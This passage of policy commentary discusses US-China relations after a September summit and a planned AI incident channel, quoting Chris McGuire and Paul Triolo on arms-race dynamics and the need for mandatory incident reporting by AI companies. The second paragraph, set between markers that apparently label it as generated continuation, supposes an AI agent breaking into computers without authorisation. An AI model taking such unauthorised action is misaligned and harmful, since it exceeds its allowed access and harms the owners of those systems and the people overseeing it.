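Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the US and China can support. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The race models suggest this position is dangerous and bad for bargaining, because neither side has given up hope of winning.

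Even the incident channel would first require domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need a system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country without authorisation. A government can't warn its rival about an incident that a company has kept to itself, so the channel depends on mandatory reporting of the kind Amodei has asked Congress for.
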